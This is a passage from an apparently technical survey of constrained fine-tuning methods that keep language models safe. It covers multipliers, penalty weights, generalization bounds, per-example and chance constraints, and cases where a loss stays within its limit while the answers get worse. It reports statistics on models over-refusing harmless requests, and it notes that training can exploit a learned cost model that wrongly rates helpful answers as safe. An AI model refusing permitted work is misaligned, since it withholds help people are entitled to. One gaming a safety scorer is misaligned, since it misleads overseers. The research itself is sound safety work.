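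This agrees with the prediction that multipliers build up through violations. Both multipliers started at 0.35 with a step size of 0.1, so raising one by 0.1 requires a net violation of 1 summed over all steps. Over 150 steps, that is an average of 0.0067 per step, more than twice the permitted change of 0.003 in the intended effect. The falling multiplier shows another weakness of this approach, which is that a long period of slack lowers the multiplier just before the constraint begins to matter.

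The multipliers then leveled off, whereas the language-model runs of Chen, Huang and colleagues swung across the limit. Li and Kasneci had tuned the starting multipliers and their step sizes separately for each model to make training stable. Their curves also average over three behaviors, so opposite swings could cancel out. The result shows that a well-tuned primal-dual method can stabilize on a small problem, but it is little evidence about runs that train millions of weights with default settings.

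Li and Kasneci state that their method does not guarantee exact feasibility and that the trained vectors satisfy the constraints only approximately. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the repaired vectors raised the share of refusals by up to 3.2 percentage points compared with no steering, although the constraint allowed no increase. The test measures the trained constraint only indirectly, because training used the probabilities of words typical of refusals, and weaker steering than the test.

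In one experiment with Llama, the constraints kept steering from increasing refusals of harmless requests. Compared with the model without steering, the full method lowered these refusals by 1.8 points. Steering without the false-refusal constraint raised them by 13.2 points, and steering without either constraint raised them by 50.4 points.

### What raising a penalty weight can achieve

Chen, Shen and colleagues analyze the common fixed-weight approach, in which training minimizes

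f(θ) + w g(θ),

where g is the loss on the safety examples and w is a fixed weight. They start from a problem with a cap on g, but their analysis does not tell a developer which w would meet a given cap.

The first bound limits the excess safety loss. Suppose some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the safety data perfectly. The minimizer's combined loss is no higher than that setting's, so its excess safety loss is at most the difference in their task losses divided by w, the weight on the safety loss. If no log-probability exceeds C in absolute value, the excess is at most 2C/w, so doubling w halves the bound. But the bound may be useless, because a long answer can easily have a log-probability of −100. With C = 100 and w = 0.9, the bound is 222.

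A second bound limits how much the safety term can reduce task performance. The excess task loss is at most w times a sum over the prompts that appear in both datasets, with each prompt's frequency in the safety data multiplied by the KL divergence between its two desired answers. If shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data and the KL divergence between their desired answers is 2, the bound is 0.02w. If there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero for every w. The bound assumes that the network can learn both datasets perfectly. In practice, learning to refuse some requests can also change the answers to similar ones.

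The direction of the trade-off follows from a simpler argument that needs neither assumption. Let w₂ be larger than w₁, and let f₁, g₁ and f₂, g₂ be the losses at the two exact minimizers. Each minimizer is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

f₁ + w₁g₁ ≤ f₂ + w₁g₂ and f₂ + w₂g₂ ≤ f₁ + w₂g₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(g₂ − g₁) ≤ 0, so the larger weight cannot give a higher safety loss. The first inequality then implies that it cannot give a lower task loss either.

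Chen, Shen and colleagues tested their analysis on Llama-2-7B with weights between 0.1 and 0.9. They first trained the model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data, so "safety" here means retaining earlier training rather than refusing harmful requests. Larger weights retained more of that training but also raised the task loss. Any successful minimization would produce this pattern on the data used for g, so the result does not confirm that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/w.

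The effect of shared prompts is better evidence for their theory. Tuning on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, reduced task performance less than tuning on Alpaca, another set of general instructions. But all these results are final losses, and no run had a stated limit, so they do not test the predictions of overshoot and oscillation. Chen, Shen and colleagues also imposed their distance cap by penalizing the squared distance, so that comparison does not test a strictly enforced cap.

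Their first bound also has terms that do not shrink as w grows. Developers often lack the data that originally made a model safe and have to use a substitute. The extra terms measure how much the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the originals. To test the effect of these differences, Chen, Shen and colleagues replaced Orca during tuning with one of two versions of Alpaca that have identical prompts. One has answers from GPT-4, like Orca, and the other has answers from an older OpenAI model. At every positive weight, the GPT-4 version preserved more of the original training than the other, and Orca preserved the most.

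## Violations on unseen data and individual examples

The last experiment showed that substitute safety data protect a model less well than the original data. An optimizer can't correct this mismatch because it works only with the constraint it is given. A run can satisfy that constraint at every iterate and still produce a model that fails on new prompts, fails badly on a few of them, or gives harmful answers that the training loss doesn't measure.

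### From training prompts to new ones

Let ĉ(θ) be the average constraint value on N training prompts and c(θ) the average over all prompts the model might receive. If the weights are chosen independently of the training prompts, the two averages are close when N is large. But training uses those prompts to set the weights, so the weights may satisfy the constraint on the training prompts and still violate it on average over all prompts.

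The standard protection is a bound that covers all weights at once. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ĉ(θ) and c(θ) differ by at most ζ for every θ. Then any weights with a training slack of at least ζ also satisfy the true constraint, whichever optimizer found them. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, built a theory of constrained training on bounds of this kind. For bounded losses, they need on the order of

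(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples to keep the excess over the limit below ε. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. Learning without constraints requires samples at the same rate.

According to the 2020 theorem, minimizing the training loss under the sampled constraints also gives a nearly optimal model. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* contains a counterexample with two candidate models. The better one lies exactly on the limit of two constraints, so any sampling error makes it violate one of them on the sample. Training therefore picks the worse model, which has twice the loss, however large the sample is. This contradicts the theorem's optimality claim but not its feasibility claim.

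The later paper instead considers training with multipliers. It proves that, at the best multipliers for the sample, some minimizer of the combined objective exceeds each true limit by at most ζ. The proof assumes bounded losses that change smoothly with the model's outputs, independent samples, a sufficiently flexible network, and weights that satisfy the constraints with some slack. The result doesn't guarantee that training finds such a minimizer. Rahimi and colleagues add that the required sample size depends on how much slack the true problem allows, which is a property of the unknown data distribution.

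### How much slack a sample needs

For losses that vary over a range B, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* gives

ζ = B√([1 + log(4(2N)^d/δ)]/N).

For a single model tested on fresh prompts, a simpler bound applies:

ζ = B√(log(1/δ)/(2N)).

Suppose the constraint allows at most 5% of prompts to degrade badly, so B = 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence. The table gives the slack each bound requires.

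| Prompts | One model, fresh prompts | Any model in a class with d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.257 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |

With 10,000 fresh prompts, a measured share of 3.7% is low enough to certify the 5% limit. If training used the same prompts, the second bound requires slack of more than 5 percentage points even at d = 8, so even a measured share of zero would not certify the limit. At d = 1 million, which is small for a language model, reducing ζ to 0.05 would take about 9.5 billion prompts. Real networks usually generalize far better than this worst case, but the bound does not show how much better.

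A developer should therefore measure the constraint on prompts not used in training. If the cap on average degradation is 0.05 and the standard deviation across prompts is 0.5, 95% confidence requires a slack of about 0.026 with 1,000 held-out prompts and 0.008 with 10,000. A limit for a smaller group of prompts is harder to check. If only 100 of the 10,000 prompts concern medical advice, the required slack for that topic is 0.08, which is larger than the cap.

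By the simpler bound, certifying all 10,000 iterates of a run on the same 10,000 held-out prompts raises the required slack only from 0.012 for a single iterate to 0.025, as long as the results never influence training.

A barrier's leftover slack can cover this sampling error. With a multiplier of 2, a barrier weight of about 0.016 leaves the required slack of 0.008. Any other method can get the same protection by lowering its cap by 0.008, which is more predictable because the barrier's slack shrinks as the multiplier grows, while the sampling error does not. Neither approach protects against overfitting of unknown size, such as the failure of the CIFAR-100 constraints on held-out images, or against new prompts that differ in kind from the sample.

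### What an average can hide

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a cap on average degradation permits severe failures. Let t be the level of degradation that counts as severe, and suppose a model degrades by t + h on a fraction p of prompts and by zero on the rest. Its average degradation is p(t + h). Whenever pt is below the cap, some positive h keeps the average within the cap, so a model can satisfy the cap and still fail severely on a fraction p of prompts.

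Suppose a degradation above 1 counts as severe. At 1, the probability of the safe answer has fallen by 63%. If 4% of prompts degrade by 1.2 and the rest don't change, the average is 0.048, so the model meets a cap of 0.05. The cap keeps the severe share below 5% if no prompt improves. But if some prompts improve, they lower the average, and the severe share can be much larger. For example, if half of the prompts improve by 1 and the other half degrade by 1.1, the average is 0.05 and the model still meets the cap.

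Adding slack by lowering the cap from 0.05 to 0.04 barely helps limit severe failures. The permitted share of prompts that fail severely drops from just under 5% to just under 4% when no prompt improves, and hardly changes when improvements can offset failures.

### A separate constraint for each example

Hounie and colleagues instead gave every training example its own constraint c_i(θ) ≤ 0 and its own multiplier λ_i. They used the augmented Lagrangian described earlier, averaged over examples, with the same penalty weight ρ for all. An example affects the constraint term only when its slack is below λ_i/ρ, so easy examples stop contributing. If an example keeps violating its limit, its multiplier keeps rising. A single constraint on the average applies the same multiplier to every example.

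Some examples may be mislabeled or have limits that are impossible to meet. A relaxed version of the problem therefore lets the limit for each example rise by u_i and adds a penalty of βu_i² to the objective. At the solution, the penalty's derivative 2βu_i equals the multiplier λ_i, so u_i = λ_i/(2β) and the limits rise most for the hardest examples.

They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Instruction following.** A Llama-7B model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of itself on ordinary requests. The probability of a standard refusal had to be high for each harmful prompt and low for each harmless one.
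- **Tool calling.** Models with about a billion weights had to choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, reporting that no suitable tool was available, and calling a tool. For each query, the right choice had to be likely enough and each of the three wrong ones unlikely enough.
- **Passage re-ranking.** A smaller model, ModernBERT-base, ranked search results and favored short passages. For each query, the relevant passage had to outscore each of nine irrelevant ones by a fixed margin.

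The table shows the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Separate constraints | Reduction from average constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 71% |
| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 | 48% |
| Re-ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 | 98% |

The worst violations shrank in every task but did not disappear. In re-ranking, neither a tighter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the long tail of violations.

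The paper reports that separate constraints also gave a better average objective in all three tasks. Its results support this for instruction following and re-ranking, but in tool calling the objective was slightly worse with separate constraints (7.5 against 7), a difference within the noise. Any model that satisfies every separate constraint also satisfies the average constraint at the same limit, so the best model under the average constraint must have an objective at least as good. Where separate constraints did better, the average-constraint runs must therefore have stopped short of their optimum or used a different limit.

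The generated answers improved too. With separate constraints, the instruction-following model refused all held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. With average constraints and the baselines, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9%. On a second set of prompts, a learned cost model classified 96% of answers as harmless with separate constraints, compared with 53% and 78% with two average limits, 71% with a fixed penalty and under 50% with SafeDPO. Relaxing the constraints kept the model closer to the reference model but lowered the harmless share to between 60% and 77%.

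In tool calling, overall accuracy was similar to that of SimPO, a common preference-tuning method, but errors were spread more evenly across query types. In re-ranking, the model matched two existing rankers' relevance score of 0.73, while a length-weighted ranking score fell from above 200 to 183 (lower is better).

### Chance constraints as a middle course

Satisfying every training example does not mean satisfying every new one. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, show what can go wrong with a problem that has one weight:

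minimize (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every possible x between 0 and 1.

The true solution is θ = 0, but training on a sample gives θ equal to the smallest x in it. If x is uniformly distributed, the smallest of 10,000 values is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If values near zero are so rare that the probability of a value below x falls like exp(−1/x), the 95% bound is 0.12, and a hundred times more data lowers it only to 0.08.

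In both cases, at most about 0.03% of new values violate the constraint. The share of violations therefore generalizes well, but the worst violation may be larger on new data. The general theorem likewise bounds the probability that a new example violates its limit, but it guarantees a near-optimal loss only if the multipliers are bounded. A multiplier is large when an example strongly affects the solution but rarely appears in the data.

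A barrier with a separate constraint for each example leaves example i a slack of μ/λ_i, so the rare, influential examples that most need a margin get the smallest one. Boero and colleagues recommend clipping the multipliers λ_i at a maximum, which amounts to letting a few examples exceed their limits at a fixed penalty per unit of violation.

A chance constraint requires degradation to stay below t on all but a fraction α of prompts. This is stricter than a limit on the average, which can be met despite many failures, and easier to satisfy than a limit on every prompt. A developer can check it by counting failures on test prompts. If none of 700 independent test prompts fails, the true failure rate is below 0.43% with 95% confidence.

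A chance constraint ignores how severe the permitted failures are, and Hounie and colleagues object to it for this reason. In practice, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the true count of failures with a smooth count, which does limit severity. With t = 0.1, α = 0.05 and their settings, if 1% of prompts degrade equally and the others don't change, the smooth count limits the degradation to 0.5, whereas the chance constraint alone sets no limit.

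They also describe an exponential count, the average of exp(β(Δ − t)), where Δ is a prompt's degradation and β sets the sharpness. It penalizes severe failures more heavily but can make the reference model infeasible, and barrier methods need a strictly feasible starting point. With t = 0.1 and β = 10, every unchanged prompt contributes 0.37, so the reference model exceeds a limit of 0.05. At β = 50, each contributes 0.007, and the reference model is strictly feasible again.

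### When the loss stays within its limit and the answers get worse

All these constraints measure a loss or a score, while users see the model's answers. Suppose the reference model responds to a harmful prompt with the stored refusal 1% of the time, with other refusals 98%, and with a harmful answer 1%. If tuning raises harmful answers to 40% at the expense of the other refusals but leaves the stored refusal at 1%, the degradation on this prompt is zero.

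Requiring a high minimum probability for the stored refusal would prevent this. If the model gives that refusal at least 90% of the time, at most 10% of its answers to the prompt can be harmful. Hounie and colleagues use such a minimum, which may help explain why their constraint carried over to generated answers. A relative cap on the loss of a long safe answer doesn't protect against this, because the probability of that answer's exact wording starts close to zero.

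*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured a case of hidden damage. It rewrote the request in each of 100 harmless training examples in four ways, keeping the original harmless answer. The versions differed in refusal loss, the average loss per token on a fixed refusal, which the paper describes as a proxy for how readily a model refuses. Before tuning, the model refused 6% of the requests in the version with the highest refusal loss and 88% in the version with the lowest.

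Tuning on these sets raised the score for harmful answers to new requests to 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in order from highest refusal loss to lowest. The score was 1.01 before tuning and 1.00 after tuning on the original examples. The four sets had the same answers, size and training budget, so checking the answers alone could not have distinguished them. The experiment imposed no constraint, so it does not show harm rising while a constraint is satisfied.

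Li and Kasneci's steering-vector experiments come closer to that, because false refusals rose in a separate test even though training had approximately met the constraint against them.

A loss can also exaggerate a change in behavior. Boero and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding problem. With clipped multipliers, its loss rose by 41.1% on problems from the more common of two sources, but its accuracy fell by only 0.7%. On problems from the rarer source, its loss fell by 11.2% and its accuracy rose by 10.0%. A cap on the loss would have given more weight to the first change, although it affected accuracy less.

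A smoother constraint can safely replace the original only if its value is never smaller than the original's. Entesari and Fazlyab's smooth count meets this condition on the data where the algorithm evaluates it. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the usual justification for smooth losses covers prediction error but not constraints such as a limit on false alarms. A model can satisfy the smooth version and violate the original, or satisfy both but perform worse than necessary.

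The same problem is less predictable with learned cost models. If a cost model rated every answer 0.1 too safe, a slack of 0.1 would cancel the error. But training favors helpful answers that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, so the error can grow as the fine-tuned model changes. A barrier cannot correct for this, because the measured slack stays the same. In the example with the stored refusal, the slack is 0.05 both before and after tuning, and no choice of μ would have pushed the model away from the harmful answers.
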